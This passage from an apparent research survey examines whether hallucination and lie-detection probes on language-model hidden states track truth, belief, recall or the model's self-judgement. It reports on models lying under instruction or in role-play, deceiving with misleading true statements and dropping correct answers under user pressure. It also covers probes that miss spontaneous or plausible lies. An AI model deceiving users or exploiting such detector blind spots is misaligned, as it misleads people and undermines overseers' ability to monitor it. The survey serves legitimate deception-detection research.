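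The experiments covered only two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four kinds of short completion, all about people. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect without using a cut-off to sort errors. They trained small models on profiles of invented people whose surnames predicted attributes such as birthplace with a chosen probability. As that probability rose, linear probes and confidence scores both became worse at recognising made-up answers about people missing from the training data. The models had never seen the right answers, so a probe could at best have detected that the person was unfamiliar, which the surname masked.

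Wang and colleagues then tested two larger models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B, on real questions. They estimated how strong an association was by how often the names in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Detection worsened steadily as this overlap increased, and most detectors were barely better than guessing in the group with the most overlap.

A probe that reads the answer may track something more specific than recall. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four question datasets. They blocked attention to the key words of the question and recorded whether a hallucination probe's prediction changed. The predictions that changed were mostly about popular subjects, and the models answered those questions more accurately. The predictions that didn't change also stayed much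 the same when the model read its answer without the question. An answer like "Columbia" is neither right nor wrong without a question, so for short answers these predictions must rest on something other than correctness.

Luo and colleagues also replaced the subject of a question with one from another question, leaving a previously correct answer in place. Many of the verdicts that depended on the question flipped. A probe that detected whether the subject and answer belong together would react to this change, but one that detected only whether the subject was familiar probably wouldn't, since the new subject was familiar too. The first kind of probe would still accept "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace. Marks and Tegmark's "close association" is a feature that such a probe could detect.

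### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Cheang and colleagues did not test whether the model could give the right answer in another context. If a model always names the same wrong woman as someone's mother, that name is its belief, and a probe that read beliefs perfectly would score the error the same as a correct answer. Their results are therefore consistent with either a probe that reads belief or one that reads recall. The table shows which cases would distinguish the two probes, assuming that each reads one property perfectly.

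| The model's answer | Would a truth probe flag it? | Would a belief probe flag it? | Would a recall probe flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guess about an unknown person | yes, if wrong | unclear, as there is no stable belief | yes |
| A wrong association it always repeats | yes | no | no |
| A wrong association, though it answers correctly elsewhere | yes | yes | no |
| A lie about a well-known fact | yes | yes | no |

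In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected errors that models make on questions they can answer correctly in other contexts. They asked each of three models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, every question six times, taking the most probable answer once and sampling at random five times. They counted the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts were right, and as not knowing it if all six were wrong. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B got all six right for 66% of questions and all six wrong for 31%.

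They then put new text before the questions that each model had always answered correctly. This text included instructions to be accurate, imitations of users with particular personalities, and ordinary requests for help. One version described a weak student called Bob who would answer and needed only half marks. The models got about 4% to 6% of these TriviaQA questions wrong, and 7% to 14% of those from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Llama had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but named the Arctic fox after an instruction to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

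Such an error resembles a lie in that the output contradicts an answer the model gives under neutral conditions, which is why Simhi and colleagues call these hallucinations "dishonest". The Arctic fox error would even count as a lie under Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition. But the prompt gave the model no instruction or incentive to answer falsely. The version with Bob is less clear, since the model may be playing a weak student.

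Six correct answers to one prompt are also limited evidence that the model knows the answer. The first test gave the model three worked examples and the second only one, so some answers may have changed because the model barely knew them. To check how they had sorted the errors, Simhi and colleagues took the average shift in activations from wrong to correct answers and added it to 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA, this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only 5% to 7% of those made without it. The gap supports the distinction, although most errors of both kinds remained.

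Larger models make such errors too. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for a final fact that ruled one out. For example, a physicist who did not formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein, yet the mention of relativity may still lead a model to answer Einstein. GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, often after answering the relevant factual questions correctly when asked them separately.

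### What probes do on these errors

A probe that reads belief should detect errors a model makes despite knowing the answer, while one that reads only recall should miss them. Simhi and colleagues found evidence that probes read more than recall. They trained linear probes at layer 15, on the last token of the answer, to separate these errors from correct answers. A probe trained with one kind of added text lost less than five percentage points when tested with another, even though the different texts led to largely different errors.

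Linear probes did only slightly worse on high-certainty errors than on errors in general, so they were detecting more than the certainty of the output. High-certainty errors made up 9% to 43% of the total, depending on the model and the measure. Methods that withhold an answer when certainty is low did well on errors in general but much worse on these.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, found a weaker signal. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about scientists where separate checks had shown that it knew the facts. Three hidden-state detectors scored AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.73, with Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA at 0.67. These scores are close to what Cheang and colleagues found for associated errors, but false beliefs cannot be the main explanation here.

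A detector that removes words from the question reached 0.91 on the same questions. Removing a misleading word that caused an error lets the right answer return, whereas removing the word that supports a correct answer mostly leaves the model undecided. The model's behaviour therefore contained evidence about its errors that the hidden-state detectors missed. This method needs a second candidate answer for comparison and many extra runs of the model.

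Other results from Tong and colleagues are harder to reconcile with a probe that reads only recall or belief. They divided errors into four types: missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the context, and unstable reasoning. Wrong knowledge accounted for 47.6% of the errors on TriviaQA. If a probe could not separate these from correct answers at all, but separated every other error perfectly, its AUROC would be

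0.476 × 0.5 + 0.524 × 1 ≈ 0.76

SAPLMA scored 0.84. The labels are approximate, so the excess may only reflect errors placed in the wrong group. The probe may also have learned which questions are hard, since *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) warns that the type of question alone gives a strong hint about whether a model will be right. Or the probe may track the model's later judgement of its own answer, which may differ from the belief behind it.

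### A lie about a well-known fact

Suppose a model follows an instruction to lie and says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. It recognises Australia and can recall Canberra, so a hallucination probe that tracks whether the model can recall the answer should not fire. The same probe would flag an honest guess about an obscure person, even though the guess is not a lie.

If the probe instead reads whether the subject and answer are associated, its output should depend on which false answer the lie uses. Such a probe would accept "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, because the two are strongly associated, but might flag a claim that Ankara is in Luxembourg. A hallucination probe could therefore look like a lie detector on datasets of mostly arbitrary false answers, even though it would miss plausible lies about the same facts. Comparing honest errors and deliberate lies within one model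 is a more direct test, as long as some of the lies are plausible.

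## Answers the model misjudges: correctness against self-judgement

A model asked whether the answer it just gave is correct usually judges accurately. A probe trained on correct and incorrect answers may therefore read this self-judgement instead of correctness. *The Truth Was Never Gone* makes the general point that when two labels agree on every training example, we cannot tell from the data which of them a probe has learned. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) looked for answers on which the two labels disagree, either because the model rejects a right answer or because it endorses a wrong one.

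### Sorting answers by fact and by verdict

Lu tested four chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on maths problems and on questions about which actor played a given character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times, with some randomness. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and randomly picked one of each per question. Because every question has both a right and a wrong answer in the set, a probe can't separate the two by recognising hard questions.

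The model then saw each answer again, followed by the question "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" Lu compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word:

p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

An answer counts as endorsed if p is at least 0.7 and as rejected if p is at most 0.3. Lu dropped a pair if either answer fell in between, since a verdict near 0.5 could easily have gone the other way. This left between 362 and 2,780 pairs for each model and domain. The table shows how two models' maths answers divide into four groups.

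| Group | Answer | Verdict | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | endorsed | 2,139 | 1,056 |
| B | correct | rejected | 168 | 1,314 |
| C | wrong | endorsed | 1,719 | 249 |
| D | wrong | rejected | 588 | 2,121 |

The smaller model endorsed 84% of these answers and the larger one 28%, so the verdict depends heavily on how readily a model answers yes.

The probes read the hidden state at the last token of the answer, before the request for a verdict. At a later position, a probe could succeed by detecting that the model is about to write "Yes". If a probe can predict the verdict from the last answer token, the model must already represent something that correlates with the verdict.

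### How a correctness label can produce a self-judgement probe

Lu computed three directions from the average hidden states of the four groups, μ_A to μ_D:

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

W_judge = ½ [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correct = ½ [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The mixed direction compares correct answers that the model endorses with wrong answers that it rejects, much as a probe would if its training data contained few answers the model misjudges. The self-judgement direction compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed. The correctness direction compares correct with wrong answers while holding the model's verdict fixed. The last two directions add up to the mixed direction.

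Suppose endorsement moves a hidden state by 1 along the first of two perpendicular axes, and rejection moves it by −1. Suppose also that correctness moves it by 0.5 along the second axis, and an error moves it by −0.5. The mixed direction is then (2, 1).

| Answer | Hidden state | Score along (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, endorsed | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 |
| Correct, rejected | (−1, 0.5) | −1.5 |
| Wrong, endorsed | (1, −0.5) | 1.5 |
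| Wrong, rejected | (−1, −0.5) | −2.5 |

The probe scores right answers that the model endorses 5 units above wrong answers that it rejects, so it would do very well on most test sets. But it also scores wrong answers that the model endorses 3 units above right answers that it rejects. For axes of length 1, this second gap is 4β² − 4α², where β is the strength of self-judgement and α is the strength of correctness, so the endorsed wrong answers score higher when β is larger than α and lower when it is smaller.

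### From maths to films and back

An ordinary hallucination probe uses correctness labels and ignores the model's own verdicts. Lu built one from the mean shift between all correct and all wrong answers in one domain, then tested it on the conflict cases in the other. In all eight model-domain combinations, the probe tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above right answers it rejected, with an AUROC between 0.567 and 0.874.

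The next table gives the two separate directions' scores on conflict cases, averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth. The two labels are exact opposites in these cases, so a correctness direction that scores 0.300 for correctness would score 0.700 for the verdict.

| Model | Tested on | Self-judgement direction, same domain | Self-judgement direction, other domain | Correctness direction, same domain | Correctness direction, other domain |
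|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | maths | 0.649 | 0.670 | 0.476 | 0.368 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | films | 0.723 | 0.750 | 0.483 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | maths | 0.652 | 0.572 | 0.693 | 0.434 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | films | 0.915 | 0.823 | 0.219 | 0.222 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | maths | 0.743 | 0.781 | 0.395 | 0.215 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | films | 0.758 | 0.708 | 0.352 | 0.286 |
| OLMo-3-7B | maths | 0.899 | 0.776 | 0.422 | 0.441 |
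| OLMo-3-7B | films | 0.867 | 0.928 | 0.315 | 0.167 |

The self-judgement direction predicts the verdict in every case, often about as well in the other domain as in its own. The correctness direction works only for Llama-3.1-8B, and only when it both comes from maths and is tested on maths.

Lu then applied the same directions, unchanged, to MMLU exam questions and a two-option version of TruthfulQA, inserting each answer letter as if the model had chosen it. Across the 16 combinations of model, source and test set, the self-judgement direction scored between 0.544 and 0.823 and the correctness direction between 0.206 and 0.487, so the pattern also holds for supplied answers.

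A model may endorse an answer only because it found the wording probable. To check this, Lu removed the part of each score that could be predicted from the response's average log probability and length. The self-judgement direction still had the higher AUROC in all eight transfers between maths and films, by 0.180 to 0.751. When Lu compared conflict cases of similar length, the difference was still at least 0.198. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, the difference remained positive in 15 of 16 cases after a similar correction that also accounted for the choice of letter.

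The direction might also reflect a general readiness to say "Yes", so Lu asked for the verdicts on MMLU and TruthfulQA again with X and Y in place of "Yes" and "No", and averaged over both ways of assigning the letters. All 16 differences stayed positive, but four were too uncertain to exclude zero because those sets contained only 13 or 4 right answers that the model rejected.

The size of this difference is weak evidence about whether there are two separate signals. Even if the two directions were identical, an AUROC of 0.75 for the verdict would mean 0.25 for correctness, a difference of 0.5. The results show that both directions track the verdict more than correctness.

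An earlier study had found that a signal about the model itself can transfer better than one about the facts. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes without truth labels. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning and computed

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. This semantic entropy is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and high when they scatter. Probes trained to predict it detected errors on new tasks better than probes trained on correctness. Kossen and colleagues suggested that a model's hidden states should encode its own uncertainty more readily than truth, which depends on outside information.

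### Correctness that an average can miss

In the worked example, the correctness direction is (0, 1), which ranks all four groups correctly. But Lu's correctness directions mostly ranked the conflict cases backwards, so the correctness and self-judgement signals probably overlap in real models.

Suppose correctness moves the hidden state along (0.8, 0.6), again with strength 0.5. Correct answers that the model rejects then lie at (−0.6, 0.3), and wrong answers that it endorses lie at (0.6, −0.3). Along (0.8, 0.6), the correct answers score −0.3 and the wrong ones score 0.3, so the wrong answers rank higher. With these strengths, this reversal occurs whenever the cosine between the correctness and self-judgement directions exceeds 0.5.

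The correctness direction still scores right answers above wrong ones when the model's verdict is the same. Endorsed answers score 1.3 when right and 0.3 when wrong, while rejected answers score −0.3 when right and −1.3 when wrong. Lu found this pattern by comparing answers to the same question across all four groups. Right answers scored higher in all eight transfers, but the verdict affected the scores about two to four times as much as correctness did. Some of the remaining gap between right and wrong answers may reflect finer differences in self-judgement, since a right answer with p = 0.99 and a wrong one with p = 0.75 both count as endorsed.

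A probe along (0, 1) would classify all four groups correctly even in the overlapping example. The mean shift can't find that direction, but logistic regression might, given enough conflict cases. Lu tested only directions built from averages and left open whether a probe fitted to the task would do better.

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, training a probe on conflict cases made a large difference. A model learned to report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 on conversations with the rival, while one trained on both kinds scored 1.000. But the prompt stated the bit, so the probe may have read a copy of it. With maths problems there is no such copy to read, because the prompt doesn't state the correct answer.

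Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, sorted a model's answers by correctness and by confidence, measured by how evenly the model spread its probability over the answer options. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, 255 features were more active on confident errors than on confident correct answers but showed no link to uncertainty. Another 700 were linked to uncertainty alone, and 102 were linked to both errors and uncertainty.

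Some information about errors is therefore separate from confidence, though the model seems to make little use of it. For 68% of the error features tested, suppressing the feature on its own left accuracy almost unchanged, whereas suppressing a single uncertainty feature could lower accuracy by 10 percentage points. Which features count as error features also depends strongly on how the questions are grouped. When Patel and colleagues split the questions at the median level of uncertainty instead of comparing the extremes, only 7.5% of the error features still qualified.

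### When a probe beats the verdict

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, found that probes outperform the model's own verdict on its answers, which they could not do if they only copied that verdict. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers from each of three models to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They then measured how often each method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one for the same question.

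P(True) was the best method without access to hidden states. A linear probe did better in all 12 combinations of model and question type, by 14% on average for Llama and 57% for Gemma. For example, Gemma had to name the company that makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. P(True) was 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", while the probe scored them 0.465 and 0.065.

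This is good evidence that hidden states contain more information than a yes-or-no question reveals. It doesn't contradict Lu, because Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested on the same four types of question and scored all answers, including those the model judged correctly. The probe may also have read a more precise version of the same judgement, which would break ties such as the one between Volvo and BMW.

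Some researchers had interpreted such gaps as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this idea on two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the answer to which a model assigned the highest probability with the answer preferred by a linear probe, and distinguished three kinds of disagreement:

- In confabulation, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure.
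- In "deception", which they put in quotation marks, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right.
- In heterogeneity, the model and the probe each do better on different questions.

The table gives the accuracy of GPT-J's answers, of the probe, and of a weighted average of the two.

| Dataset | Model's answer | Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
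| SciQ (science questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning their confidence more closely matched how often they were right. Part of it also came from training on labelled examples, which the models had not had. After similar training, GPT2-XL's own answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK.

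Only CREAK produced a notable number of "deception" cases, but GPT-J's answers there were no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt format and thought a better one probably existed, so the model may have misinterpreted the prompt. Disagreement between a probe and a model's answer is therefore weak evidence of a lie.

### From a verdict to a belief

A lie detector has to track what a model believes, whether or not it is true. *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines its target as a "knowing falsehood", a statement that the model believes to be false. If the part of a hallucination probe that transfers is the model's own judgement of its answer, the probe is more useful for detecting lies but less reliable for detecting errors. It would miss a misconception that the model believes, which is a hallucination but not a lie, and wrongly flag a correct answer that the model doubts.

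Lu's evidence supports this only in part, because a verdict is not the same as a belief, which has to be consistent. Lu chose questions that each model had answered both correctly and incorrectly within eight attempts. The belief check used by von Klinski and colleagues would have discarded many of these questions. Because of this selection, Lu's counts also do not show how often a model's verdict conflicts with the facts in ordinary use.

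Lu's main analyses also rely on one wording of the prompt that asks a model to judge its own answers, and Qwen2.5-14B rejected more than half of its correct maths answers when asked that way. Lu acknowledges that the direction may track familiarity, fluency or commitment to an answer. The largest of the four models has 14 billion parameters, so the balance between the two signals could differ in more capable models.

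It is also unclear how much of this judgement is specific to the model that makes it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes trained on another model's hidden states often did about as well as probes trained on the model's own, partly because the models got the same questions right. On questions where one model was right and the other wrong, the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for factual questions and none for maths. A probe can therefore detect some of what a particular model knows, but much of its score may come from how difficult a question is for any model.

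Different measures of a model's self-judgement can also disagree. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe on the correctness of a model's first answers and kept it unchanged while a simulated user replied. When the user only asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and it repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on questions outside its training data, while P(True) rose by only 0.01. The probe's estimate also rose when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it, so Tran concludes that the probe follows the answer the model keeps. On questions outside the training data, this pattern was clear for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models.

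When the user insisted on a wrong answer and Qwen2.5-7B gave up a correct one, both signals fell, P(True) by about 0.85 on average and the probe's score by 0.35. The model had given an answer that it rated as probably false, which is close to a lie, although nobody had told it to lie.

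## False statements made in role-play: what lie probes track

A system prompt can make a model contradict its usual answers without telling it to lie. After the prompt "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", Llama 3.3 70B replies that the government filmed the Moon landing on a Hollywood set. Von Klinski and colleagues used answers like this to test whether lie probes flag false statements that fit a role. They wrote 1,486 yes-or-no questions and had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answer each twice, once as the default assistant and once as one of 15 personas, giving 8,916 responses. Five personas are from the present day (such as a flat-earther), five from fiction (such as a Harry Potter wizard) and five from history (such as a medieval physician). The prompts describe the character without dictating answers. The first author checked that the default answers were true and that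 the persona answers fitted the character's false beliefs.

### Whose belief counts

Von Klinski and colleagues judge lies by what the default assistant believes, so they count all the persona answers as lies. If they went by the persona's belief instead, the conspiracy theorist would be sincere and lie only by saying that the landing was real. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that either reading is clearly right. They compare a model playing a role to an actor or a novelist, who says false things to an audience that knows they are fiction. One could then call everything said in a role false, even when the character tells the truth, or say that fiction is not false at all.

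Their experiments suggest that whether a role changes a model's beliefs depends on the prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Pro played a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it wrote stage directions about its own posture and gaze. In roles from the same benchmark, it almost always dropped the character once the user said it could stop role-playing. But when a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, the researchers found it very hard to persuade it otherwise. They think this prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its statements mistaken but honest.

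Anthropic describes a hypothetical case that neither definition handles. A model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If its developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob doesn't know about them, and Alice never answers, so neither character lies. The default assistant's belief doesn't help either, because the default assistant would consistently give the same denial.

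Some evidence suggests that a model's representation of truth stays much the same during ordinary role-play. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) gave Llama 3.3 70B historical personas such as Charles Darwin and applied truth probes to false statements the persona would have accepted, for example that light waves travel through an ether. On their scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

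| What changed the model | Rise in the probe's score | How often the model defended false claims when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| A longer training process meant to instil a character | 0.124 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

In emergent misalignment, training a model on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general. The score in that row is for claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities. Prompting alone also changed what the model said but had little effect on its representation of truth. This supports using the default assistant's belief for prompted personas, but gives weaker support for using it for models trained deeply into a character.

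The probes may partly track plausibility, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. The persona's false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning, so they must have scored about 0.38 before it, well above the average for false statements.

### Both answers under one persona prompt

In the original dataset, a probe could score perfectly by recognising the system prompt, since every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore placed both answers after the persona prompt. The conspiracy theorist says the moon landing was real in one version and staged in the other, so a probe can only tell them apart by the answer.

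This change also reverses some other relationships. In the original data, the honest answer was the more probable one in 83% of pairs. Under the persona prompt, the false answer is the one the model would give itself, and it also follows the instruction to play the role. To examine such confounds separately, the researchers built three sets of conflict cases:

- For likelihood, the model reads 16 rounds of a quiz that awards a point for each wrong answer, mostly with wrong answers filled in. When the next question is whether 11 is a prime number, "No" is then more probable than "Yes".
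- For persona belief, the model plays Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The prompt adds that the reply may agree or disagree with Nora. The two replies give 42 and 13.
- For compliance, the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting rule and the wrong answer follows it, as in the earlier example with "(13)" and "[11]".

The researchers tested eight earlier probes and a version of the truth probe that they adapted for chat. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. As before, a score near 1 suggests that a probe tracks correctness, and a score near 0 suggests that it tracks the confound.

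| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| True facts after honest or dishonest instructions (Apollo probe) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| A similar contrast, using principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
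| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Did-You-Lie probe) | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
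| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier probe fails at least one test, and nearly all fail the compliance test. The one that appears to pass it, with 0.956, ranks answers backwards on the ordinary persona data. With its sign reversed, it would score 0.804 there and 0.044 on compliance, much like the others. But a low compliance score doesn't necessarily mean that a probe represents obedience. The wrong brackets are themselves a mistake, so a probe that reacts to any kind of error could also rank "(13)" low.

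The Apollo and Did-You-Lie probes score below chance when both answers follow the same persona prompt. Inserting text that the model would not have written is not enough to cause this, because the Apollo probe scored 0.819 and the Did-You-Lie probe 0.991 when the researchers put both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues attribute the failures at least partly to the three confounds, but the compliance test does not predict which probes fail under the persona prompt. The probe trained on two replies to the same prompt had the worst compliance score (0.032) but the best persona score of the earlier probes (0.901). On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder sets but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

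The definition of a lie may explain part of that result. The persona prompt still applies when the follow-up question is asked, so a conspiracy theorist who calls the Moon landing real is saying something the character believes is false. If lies are defined by the persona's beliefs, every label in this test is reversed, and 0.171 becomes 0.829. The probe may then be detecting lies reasonably well under the definition that von Klinski and colleagues rejected. The test with Nora could miss this because its prompt leaves the model free to disagree with her.

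### Training on true answers that disobey

The new probe's training data starts with Marks and Tegmark's affirmative and negated sentences about cities and translations, with chemical symbols as a third topic. The researchers added questions that follow an order such as "No matter the question, always answer with No." When the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O, they label "Yes" honest, even though it disobeys the order, and "No" dishonest. The model gives the obedient wrong answer over 99% of the combined probability of the two answers, so a probe that tracked obedience or likelihood instead of truth would mislabel these examples.

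The probe is a logistic regression on the token that ends the reply, which is the same in every example. Across the three models, it scored at least 0.988 on the confounder sets and at least 0.900 on both versions of the persona data. Von Klinski and colleagues say its success on compliance and likelihood is unsurprising, because its training data break those two links. The persona results are better evidence that it generalises, because its training data contain no flat-earther or medieval physician personas.

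Some of the improvement comes from which token the probe reads. Moving the original truth probe from the last token of the statement to the token that ends the turn raised its score on the separate prompts from 0.628 to 0.900. Adding the forced wrong answers to the chat version then raised its compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and its score under the shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.976.

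Fictional characters remain the hardest for the probe. Under the shared prompt, it scored 0.892 on the Harry Potter wizard in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3. The researchers suggest that models have been trained on so much text about these characters' worlds that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real world.

### When truth and the prescribed answer coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives a more general account of why obedience can pass for truth. In its secret-bit game, described earlier, the true bit and the answer that the task prescribes are always the same when the model talks to an ally, which the paper calls perfect aliasing. A probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either. When the model has to lie to a rival, the two are opposites, and therefore

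AUROC for the truth + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

The probe that scored 0.006 for the truth therefore scored 0.994 for the prescribed answer. Good results on new examples of the same kind do not show which of the two a probe tracks. Two probes for Llama-3.1-8B, trained under different versions of the system prompt, both classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 for the truth and the other 0.986.

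Training on both kinds of conversation separates the labels, much as the forced wrong answers do in von Klinski and colleagues' work. The probe trained this way also had about twice as many examples, which may partly explain its better score. This training requires labelled examples of the model lying, which a developer may not have.

In another version of the game, the prompt did not state the bit, and Gemma-2-9B had to work it out by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying from the prompt. However, the model deceived rivals less reliably in this version.

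Probes that learn from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions have a related problem, because their labels record the instruction. If the two instructions are equally common, the label agrees with whether the model actually lied in a share of cases equal to

½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the rate of lying under that instruction. If a model lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 70% under the deceptive one, the labels are right in 82.5% of cases. The Apollo probe's training facts are all true, so both rates are 0 and the agreement is 50%, no better than a coin toss. The exact wording matters a great deal too. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Natarajan and colleagues traced 70.6% of the variation in their probes' AUROC to the choice of instruction pair.

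### Lies without an instruction, and lies with the same words

If a probe relies on the instruction, it should do worse on spontaneous lies. This fits Luikham's finding that probes trained on instructed deception did worse on spontaneous deception than the reverse. The labels may also have contributed. Luikham labelled instructed replies by the instruction but had a language model read and label the spontaneous ones, and suggests that these noisier labels may have made the probe trained on them rely less on features of one setting. The two directions overlap mainly once the model is replying. Their cosines in the reply were 0.52 for invented facts and 0.44 for omissions, but only 0.05 and 0.01 at the last token of the prompt.

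*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a much larger gap. Its detectors separated prompted deception from truthful replies with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00, but spontaneous deception with 0.53 to 0.72. At the cut-off used in practice, they flagged 9% of the spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those from a 70-billion-parameter model. Spontaneous cases made up 4% to 9% of the deceptive test replies. If they were as rare in the training data, a detector could fit that data well without detecting spontaneous lies.

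Wording can also cause a probe to flag honest statements as lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) computed "persona directions" by averaging a model's hidden states while it played deceptive characters and subtracting the average for honest ones. They tested these directions on cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. In Llama 3.3 70B, a direction based on characters who pretend not to know things flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the honest denials.

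The researchers then kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Three persona directions scored between 0.712 and 0.721, while the best 2.5% of random directions scored above 0.733. The researchers also built a knowledge direction by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. This direction scored 0.793 in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, above the random range in both. It was barely above that range in Qwen and fell inside it in Gemma, where the test had only 34 lies. The false and honest denials answer different questions, so some of the score may come from the questions themselves. Still, contrasting answerable with unanswerable questions worked better in Llama and Mistral than contrasting deceptive with honest characters.

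### True statements that mislead

Smith and colleagues propose that a detector of known falsehoods could also catch strategic deception, if necessary by questioning the model afterwards. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, objects that a speaker can deceive without saying anything false. In an American perjury case, an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one, which was true but concealed that he had also had a personal account.

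Berger took 97 questions based on Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and gave each an honest answer, a false one and a misleading one that is not false. For the question of what industry Broadcom works in, for example, a misleading answer is that the company originally manufactured LEDs. When shown two examples and asked to deceive without lying, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading answer 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B only 22 times.

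Berger then trained truth probes on separate sentences, presented either alone or as replies to a question. The table shows how often the probes classified each kind of answer as false.

| Model | Training format | False answers | Misleading answers | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sentence alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Question and reply | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Sentence alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
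| Gemma-2-9B | Question and reply | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Sentence alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
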